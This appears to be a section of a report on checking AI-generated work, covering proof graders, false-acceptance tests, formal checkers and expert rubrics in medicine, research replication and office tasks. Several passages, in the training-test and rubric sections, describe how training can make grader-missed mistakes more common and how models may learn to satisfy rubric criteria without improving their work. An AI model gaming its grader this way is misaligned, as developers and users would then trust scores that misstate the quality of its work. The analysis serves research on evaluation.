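The final model started with 64 proofs of each contest problem and checked each proof 64 times. It revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts then marked the highest-scoring proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90.

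These results are good evidence that a model can learn to check proofs well enough to improve its own. They are weaker evidence about its false acceptance rate, because only four of the 24 problems ended without a complete solution. The researchers say the model typically identified the real faults in its failed proofs. They also report that its proofs improved over several revisions, but the final grader scored those proofs, so the experts' marks are stronger evidence.

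### Using a program with fixed rules

A proof assistant can provide a reward without anyone reading the proof. The model earns 1 if the proof assistant's kernel accepts its formal proof and 0 if it doesn't. Someone else has to supply the theorem statement, because a model that wrote its own could earn the reward by proving an easier theorem. Shao and colleagues note that AlphaProof, a system that searches for formal proofs, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, though it needed a lot of computing power. Another system, Seed-Prover, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad.

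Simpler programs can make mistakes even when they only compare final answers. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes tests of five such programs. One could drop an exponent and read a² as a, and another sometimes stalled. Two others wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers more often. The program the researchers preferred could still misjudge answers in an unusual format.

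For some tasks, researchers can prove that a checker never accepts a wrong answer. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained a very small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove that its answer was right. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6. The proof is a pair of whole numbers, −1 and 3, for which

84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6.

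The checker first confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any other number that divides both must also divide 84a + 30b, which equals 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If the model answered 3, no integers a and b would make 84a + 30b equal 3, because 84a + 30b is always a multiple of 6.

A model that had learned to give answers, but not to produce these proofs, was right 99.8% of the time. The table shows the results after Amit and colleagues trained the model to produce the proofs.

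| Training | Right answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then rewards from the checker | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Training with rewards from the checker improved the model, but slowly. A failed proof received no reward, even if it was nearly correct, so the model first had to learn from examples to produce some valid proofs. It learned much faster when the examples also included steps from Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find the two numbers.

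The 99.8% is an average, so it doesn't show whether a particular answer is right, but a valid proof does. The checker never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects right answers that lack a valid proof, and the best model still gave some of those. However, each kind of task needs its own checker, and Amit and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind.

### Judging a solution by what it helps to solve

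Another way to judge a solution is to see whether its method works on similar problems. A student who follows a worked example that expands (x + 3)² to x² + 9 will probably expand (x + 5)² to x² + 25. A teacher who has the answer to the second problem can then see that something is wrong with the worked example.

Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to research-level mathematics in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*. They gave a model a difficult problem with a proposed solution, then asked it to solve related problems whose answers they knew. They scored the solution by the share of these attempts that succeeded. In one example, a wrong solution confused two quantities that both depend on a certain group. One related problem was the same question about a different group, where repeating the confusion would probably give another wrong answer.

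Experts wrote the problems, the related questions and the solutions. For each of 70 original problems, the researchers also collected nine AI-written solutions, four right and five wrong. When GPT-OSS-120B judged these solutions directly, it ranked a right one first 67.2% of the time. The new method raised this to 76.3%. It also raised the chance that a right solution scored higher than a wrong one from 71.4% to 79.6%. Direct judging had as many repeated attempts, so extra computing power does not explain the improvement.

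The gain was smaller for Qwen3-235B, for which that chance rose from 69.5% to 71.4%. The method ranks solutions without showing which are good enough to accept, and a wrong solution may still contain a useful idea. It also needs related problems with known answers. Son and colleagues asked experts to write questions that would be easy for someone who understood the original problem, but nobody yet understands an open problem that well. The method is therefore better for deciding which solutions experts should read first than for replacing the experts.

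### A test before using a grader

Before relying on a grader, a developer can give it solutions that practitioners know are wrong and count how many it accepts. Suppose it accepts none of 300. If its false acceptance rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%.

The bound depends heavily on the number of wrong solutions:

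| Known-wrong solutions, none accepted | Upper bound on the false acceptance rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if DeepSeekMath-V2 had caught the faults in all four of its incomplete contest solutions, four cases would be too few to rule out a false acceptance rate of 50%.

The calculation works only if the test resembles the grader's real work and the results are independent. This puts several conditions on the test:

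- The wrong solutions should come from the same model and the same kinds of problem that the grader will face.
- Each should be for a different problem, because ten attempts at one problem may all contain the same mistake.
- Practitioners should find the mistakes without seeing the grader's verdicts.
- The developer should use a new set after changing the grader. Out of 20 versions that each have a true rate of 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one will accept none of its 300 wrong solutions.

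The grader also has to accept most of a separate set of correct solutions, since a program that rejects everything would pass the first part.

Collecting the solutions takes a lot of expert time. The experts who marked *Hard2Verify* spent about two and a half hours on each one, so 300 would take them about 750 hours. Developers could save time by inserting mistakes into correct proofs, but a grader that catches those may still miss the mistakes that a model makes by itself.

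A rate of 1% may also be too high. In the earlier example, where only 2% of submitted proofs were correct, about a third of the accepted proofs were still wrong at that rate. A rate of 0.1% would reduce this to about 5%, but confirming it would take roughly 3,000 known-wrong proofs.

### Why training calls for a new test

Using the grader in training changes the work it has to judge. Suppose it catches every kind of mistake except one, which appears in 3 out of every 1,000 wrong proofs. Its false acceptance rate is then below 1%, and it has a 41% chance of accepting none of the proofs in a sample of 300 wrong ones.

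If training makes the mistakes that the grader catches a hundred times rarer but leaves the kind it misses as common as before, the 1,000 wrong proofs fall to about 13, and 3 of those contain the mistake that the grader misses. Its false acceptance rate has risen from 0.3% to 23%, although the grader has not changed.

In this example, the model makes no more undetectable mistakes than before and writes far fewer wrong proofs overall. The result could be worse in practice because training can also make undetectable mistakes more common, as in the previous section. Choosing the highest-rated of many proofs can also favour proofs with these mistakes, so the test should use proofs selected in the same way.

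A developer therefore has to repeat the test after training, and whenever the problems, the grader or the model that writes the solutions changes. A checker that provably never accepts a wrong answer, such as the one for greatest common divisors, doesn't need retesting, because its guarantee holds no matter which model wrote the answer.

A full test after every round of training would cost too much, but smaller tests can detect large changes. A grader that accepts 23% of wrong proofs would have less than a one in 2,000 chance of rejecting all 30 in a new set. A developer could run a 30-proof test after each round and save the 300-proof test for the version that people will rely on.

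## Can work outside mathematics be broken into steps that practitioners can check?

Most professional work contains some steps that practitioners can check. Outside mathematics, though, they often disagree about those steps, and a piece of work can be poor even when every step passes. Breaking an argument into steps works well in mathematics because proofs usually meet four conditions:

- the premises are written down, so everyone judges a step against the same information;
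- a reader can judge each step without having to judge the others;
- competent practitioners agree about each step;
- if every step is correct and none is missing, the whole is correct.

The directors' pricing decision meets few of these conditions. The directors can write down their costs and past sales, but they could agree on every forecast and still differ over how much risk the company should take. Other kinds of work fall between this decision and a mathematical proof.

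### Software

A programmer can state the premises in a specification, which describes what a program has to do. Suppose a car park charges nothing for the first hour and £2 for each further hour or part of an hour. A function that calculates the charge should return £0 for 60 minutes, £2 for 61 and £4 for 121. Any two programmers who read the rule will agree on those answers, and a computer can test the function against them almost instantly.

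Programmers can also check each function separately, assuming the others work, just as someone checking one line of a proof assumes the earlier lines are correct. But a test covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. The function could pass all three tests and still overcharge drivers who stay past midnight.

Functions that pass their own tests may also fail to work together. If one function returns the length of a stay in minutes and the next takes it in hours, a 90-minute stay will cost £178. The specification has to cover the data passed between functions as well as what each function does.

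Keeping a program running is harder to divide into steps. Beckett describes the 2017 failure of Amazon's S3 storage service. An operator was following a written procedure to remove a few servers from a system used for billing, but mistyped one input and removed many more. Some of those servers supported other parts of S3, including the index of where every object in the region was stored, and restarting the affected systems took hours. The procedure was sound, but the command's effect depended on the state of the whole system, and the operator had no complete description of that state.

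Engineers reduce this risk by exposing a change to limited traffic first and comparing the results statistically. This checks the outcome, so they can catch a bad change even if they disagree about the reasoning behind it.

### Medicine

HealthBench tests how well AI models answer health questions. Physicians read a conversation and a model's reply, then judged whether the reply met a single criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements covered 29,511 different combinations of conversation, reply and criterion, and 94% of these combinations had exactly two.

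The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, because they said the criterion was met 77% of the time. Two physicians who ignored the reply and said "met" at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²).

Whether physicians disagreed depended more on the particular case than on strict or lenient physicians or a few badly written criteria. The choice of criterion explained 4% to 7% of the variation in whether they disagreed, and most of the rest depended on the case. Physicians disagreed most about replies of borderline quality. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points.

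Missing information made a clearer difference. A separate group of physicians had agreed on what kind of uncertainty some of the conversations contained.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only uncertainty in the medicine itself | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

These results support the condition that premises should be explicit. Physicians can agree that a reply should admit that the evidence is unclear. But if the conversation leaves out the patient's age or other medicines, each physician may make different assumptions about them. Supplying the missing facts should therefore reduce disagreement, though probably not by much, since these labels explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

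Some of the disagreement may come from individual physicians being inconsistent. No physician judged the same HealthBench case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. For biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, they gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. Breaking the work into smaller steps may not help much if the same practitioner judges the same step differently on different occasions.

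### Replicating research

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers by writing the code from scratch. For each paper, the researchers worked with one of its authors to write a rubric in the form of a tree. The top item states that the paper's main contributions have been reproduced, and the branches below divide this into methods, experiments and results. The researchers kept splitting items until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 items at the ends of the branches across the 20 papers, each marked pass or fail.

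One of these items requires a program to rescale a number to between 0 and 1, multiply it by 32 and round down. If the rescaled number is 0.4, the result should be 12. Two programmers reading the code would agree on whether it does this as easily as two people checking a line of algebra.

Making the premises explicit took more work because published papers leave out details. Their authors supplied written clarifications and helped decide which results mattered. Each item has a weight, and the score for a branch is the weighted average of the scores for the items below it. Suppose a branch has one item for implementing a method and another for reproducing the main result. An attempt that passes only the first scores 50% if the weights are equal, but 25% if the result counts three times as much.

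The paper being replicated does not determine these weights. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of their rubrics would be "no less valid". An attempt that passes every item scores 100% whatever the weights, but the best agent in the main test averaged only 21%, so its score depended on how the items were weighted.

Marking one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so the researchers tested AI models as judges. They marked attempts at five papers themselves and counted how often each model's verdict on an item matched theirs. OpenAI's o3-mini matched on 83% of items, compared with 48% for random verdicts, and cost about $66 per attempt. The 83% does not measure how often two experts would agree, because the human verdicts served as the answer key.

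### Professional office work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and finance. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and each task took an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the finished work without being told whether a person or a model had produced it. Each comparison took more than an hour.

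The graders judged whole pieces of work, so GDPval does not test agreement on individual steps. The tasks' premises were unusually clear. Graders rated 89% of the tasks as well specified, and the instructions included context that office workers often have to find themselves.

To measure agreement, the researchers scored a verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the person's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so it is 0.5 if only one of them calls a tie. Agreement averaged 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between an expert and an automated grader based on GPT-5.

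Chance agreement depends on how often graders give each verdict. If they chose among the three at random, the average difference between two verdicts would be 4/9, so agreement would be about 56%. If they preferred the person's work 80% of the time and the model's 20%, with no ties, chance agreement would be 68%. This may partly explain why agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work rarely won. Patwardhan and colleagues add that weak work is easier to tell apart from an expert's.

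The researchers do not consider the automated grader a full substitute for an expert, although it agreed with experts only five percentage points less often than a second expert did. Its agreement with experts was lower on work by OpenAI's more capable models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own answers.

The experts also cared about more than correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy, such as getting calculations right. Two managers could agree about every fault in both models' work and still prefer different models.

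### Judging a research paper as a whole

In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, measured agreement on a judgement that was not broken into steps. They sent some papers to two separate committees, and each recommended acceptance or rejection. Reviewers considered whether a paper was original and important as well as whether it was correct. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 882 papers.

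The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. They accepted 22.7% of papers on average, and if they had decided at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). Agreement looks worse if you count only accepted papers. About half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other, compared with 77% if the decisions had been random.

The organisers later showed committee chairs the other committee's reviews of papers the two had disagreed on. In 48% of responses, the chairs said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Sometimes one committee had found a serious fault that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof. Naming the faulty step would probably settle a case like that, but it would help less if both committees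 saw the same strengths and weaknesses and disagreed about how much the paper mattered.

The table compares these figures. The last column shows how far agreement moved from the chance level towards 100%.

| What people judged | Who was compared | Agreement | Chance agreement | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion for a medical reply | Physicians | 77.5% | 65% | 36% |
| A whole research paper | Two committees | 77.0% | 65% | 35% |
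| Which piece of office work was better | Two experts | 70.8% | 56% | 34% |
| Which piece of office work was better | An expert and an automated grader | 65.7% | 56% | 23% |
| One item in a replication rubric | Human graders and o3-mini | 83% | 48% | 67% |

Physicians who judged one criterion at a time agreed barely more than committees that judged whole papers. But each committee pooled the views of several reviewers while each physician judged alone, so this doesn't show that splitting work is useless. A fair test would have the same practitioners judge the same work both whole and in parts. The HealthBench figure does show that people can write a separate criterion for each quality they care about and still disagree about whether a reply meets it. Agreement was higher on PaperBench, perhaps because its items are more concrete, though that figure compares a model's judgments with people's.

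### Giving each sub-question to a different worker

Factored cognition means answering a hard question by splitting it into small sub-questions and giving each to a person or model that sees little else. To find out whether a company can repay a loan, one worker could look up what it owes, another what it earns, and a third when the payments fall due, so none of them has to read all the accounts. But if most of the earnings arrive in December and the payment is due in June, three correct answers could still lead to the wrong conclusion unless someone compares the dates.

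Ought, a research organisation that worked on factored cognition, tried step-by-step checking on a simple problem in its tutorial *Checking reasoning steps*. A baker makes four batches of two dozen biscuits and shares them equally among 16 people. The solution has four steps: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 12 × 8 = 96 biscuits, 96 ÷ 16 = 6 each, and a statement of the answer. For each step, a language model saw only the question and the solution up to that point, and estimated the probability that the step was correct, assuming the earlier ones were.

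The model gave the four steps probabilities of about 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83. All four are correct, but multiplying the estimates gives the whole solution only an 18% chance of being right. The multiplication is valid because each estimate assumes that the earlier steps are correct. The result is too low because the model gave easy arithmetic low probabilities. Ought found that the model was more confident about the last step alone than about the whole answer, and left readers to work out how anyone could be confident in a long chain of steps. Small doubts cause the same difficulty in the debate methods described earlier.

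Some newer systems attach pass-or-fail checks to each part of an AI agent's task. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a planning model divides the task and writes the checks before a smaller model does the work. The checks are short programs when the output has a definite form, and instructions for another model when checking it requires judgement. A part passes only if it passes all its checks. If it keeps failing, the planning model draws up a new plan.

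The table shows the share of tasks completed correctly with GPT-4.1 as the planner. The middle column is for a similar system in which a model checked each part against its instructions, with no specially written checks.

| Type of task | GPT-4.1 working alone | Split task, general checking | Split task, specific checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that draw on several documents | 68.4% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
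| Short programs | 90.2% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| Harder programs | 36.5% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| School mathematics | 91.8% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 40.8% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

Specific checks gave the best result every time, but on olympiad problems they barely beat GPT-4.1 working alone. Splitting a task into steps can also make results worse. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, the system answered 64.6% of the document questions correctly, compared with 84.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that planning can be harder than answering when a model is already good at the task. The planner also writes its own checks, so an error in how it interprets the task may also appear in the checks.

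People can judge the steps instead. In *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked each step as correct or incorrect in 485 tasks that required a model to use tools such as a search engine and a calculator, and they rewrote the incorrect steps. The researchers then showed 16 models pairs of steps, one wrong and one corrected, and asked which was better. The best model, o1-preview, chose the corrected step 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

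The annotators counted a step as correct if it was a reasonable move towards the answer. This standard is looser than the one for a proof, where each step must follow from earlier steps. For example, someone comparing the populations of two cities could reasonably look up either city first.

### Where agreement ends in a medical recommendation

Suppose a doctor advises a man with an irregular heartbeat to take a drug that prevents strokes but can cause serious bleeding. The table breaks the recommendation into steps, using invented figures.

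| Step | Kind of step | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The patient is 74 and has never had a serious bleed. | Fact | Read his medical records |
| 2. In a study of untreated patients, 40 in 1,000 had a stroke within a year. | Fact | Read the study |
| 3. His risk is about the same as theirs. | Inference | Compare him with the patients in the study |
| 4. In trials, the drug prevented 60% of strokes and caused 15 extra serious bleeds a year per 1,000 patients. | Fact | Read the trials |
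| 5. Among 1,000 patients like him, the drug would prevent 24 strokes a year and cause 15 serious bleeds. | Inference | Do the arithmetic |
| 6. Preventing 24 strokes is worth causing 15 serious bleeds. | Value judgement | Ask what matters to the patient |
| 7. He should take the drug. | Inference | Confirm that it follows from steps 5 and 6 |

Doctors should be able to agree on steps 1, 2 and 4, because they can look up the answers. Step 5 follows by multiplication if steps 2 to 4 are right. But step 3 takes judgement, because the patient may be fitter or frailer than most people in the study. If his risk of a stroke is 25 in 1,000, the drug would prevent only 15 strokes, one for every serious bleed it causes.

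Step 6 is different because doctors can disagree about it even if they agree on all the numbers. If a serious bleed is as bad as a stroke, the drug's net benefit is equivalent to preventing 9 strokes per 1,000 patients. If a bleed is twice as bad, the drug's net harm is equivalent to causing 6 strokes. The benefit and harm are equal when a bleed is 24/15, or 1.6, times as bad as a stroke.

The doctor can therefore replace steps 6 and 7 with a conditional: if the patient thinks a serious bleed is less than 1.6 times as bad as a stroke, he should take the drug. Other doctors can check this without sharing his values, just as mathematicians can check that a theorem follows from axioms they reject. The doctor still has to ask the patient how bad a bleed would be compared with a stroke, and the patient may find it hard to give a number, especially because some strokes are much worse than others.

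Value judgements are common in medical criteria, but they do not explain most of the disagreement among HealthBench's physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify the criteria as factual, procedural or normative (calling for an evaluation). About 70% were normative by majority vote. Physicians disagreed somewhat more about criteria with more normative wording, but wording and length together explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement. The classification is also uncertain, because one model classified 91% of the criteria as normative and another 71%. Many of the disagreements may instead resemble step 3, where doctors have the same aim but judge the case differently.

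### Can a rubric capture the quality of the whole?

Developers can use a rubric for training as well as testing. A grader marks each criterion, and the total points become the reward. HealthBench's criteria, for example, are worth between −10 and +10 points each, with negative points for faults. If this works well, developers could train models on any expert work for which practitioners can write criteria, even work with no single right answer. Critics worry that models will learn to satisfy the criteria without doing better work.

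Starace and colleagues argue that rubrics can turn a complex, loosely defined task into simpler, better-defined ones. They expect rubrics to become easier to write as AI judges improve, because a more reliable judge can handle larger rubric items. The marking schemes described earlier, which brought models' scores for proofs closer to experts' scores, support breaking tasks down. So does a second experiment in ToolComp, where Nath and colleagues trained graders on either single steps or final answers. The step-trained graders were better at ranking a correct solution first, by 19% for solutions from a base model and 11% for those from a fine-tuned one. But these tasks all had final answers that a program could check, so the result may not extend to work without such answers.

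GDPval offers some evidence that attending to checkable details can improve a piece of work as a whole. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work for errors, look at the layout of its files and avoid unnecessary words, experts judging the finished work as a whole preferred GPT-5's work about five percentage points more often.

A letter to the patient with the irregular heartbeat illustrates the critics' concern. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for explaining the benefit of the drug, 3 for the risk of bleeding, 2 for asking what he prefers and 2 for arranging a follow-up appointment. A letter that includes all four, but scattered among twenty other warnings, scores 10 even if he can't tell from it what to do. A clear letter that leaves out the appointment scores 8. The rubric's author could add points for clarity, but graders would then have to agree on which letters are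 clear. A rubric may also give no credit for a good approach that its author did not think of, just as models left correct answers out of the answer keys.

PaperBench shows how much a score can change when graders check only the easier parts. In a cheaper version, the judge checks only whether the code appears correct, without running it or comparing the results with the paper's. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on this version and 24.4% on the full one. Some of this difference is expected, since getting results is harder than writing code. But the correlation between the two scores was 0.48, so one explains less than a quarter of the variation in the other, and the easier score is a poor guide to whether an attempt replicates the paper.

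Training could widen such gaps because it moves a model's answers away from those its grader learned from, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains. A rubric that is good for marking finished work may therefore be a poor reward, as the lenient graders were in the earlier training experiments.

The case for rubrics is strongest for work like replication, where the items are concrete and passing all of them amounts to success. It is weaker for medical advice, where physicians often disagree about a single criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better rubrics alone will not remove most of that disagreement. The agreement figures from HealthBench, PaperBench and GDPval all come from marking finished work, so they don't show what happens when a model trains on a rubric. To test that, researchers could train a model on rubric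 scores, then have practitioners who have not seen the rubric compare its work before and after training. If the scores rose but the practitioners did not prefer the later work, the critics would be right about that rubric.
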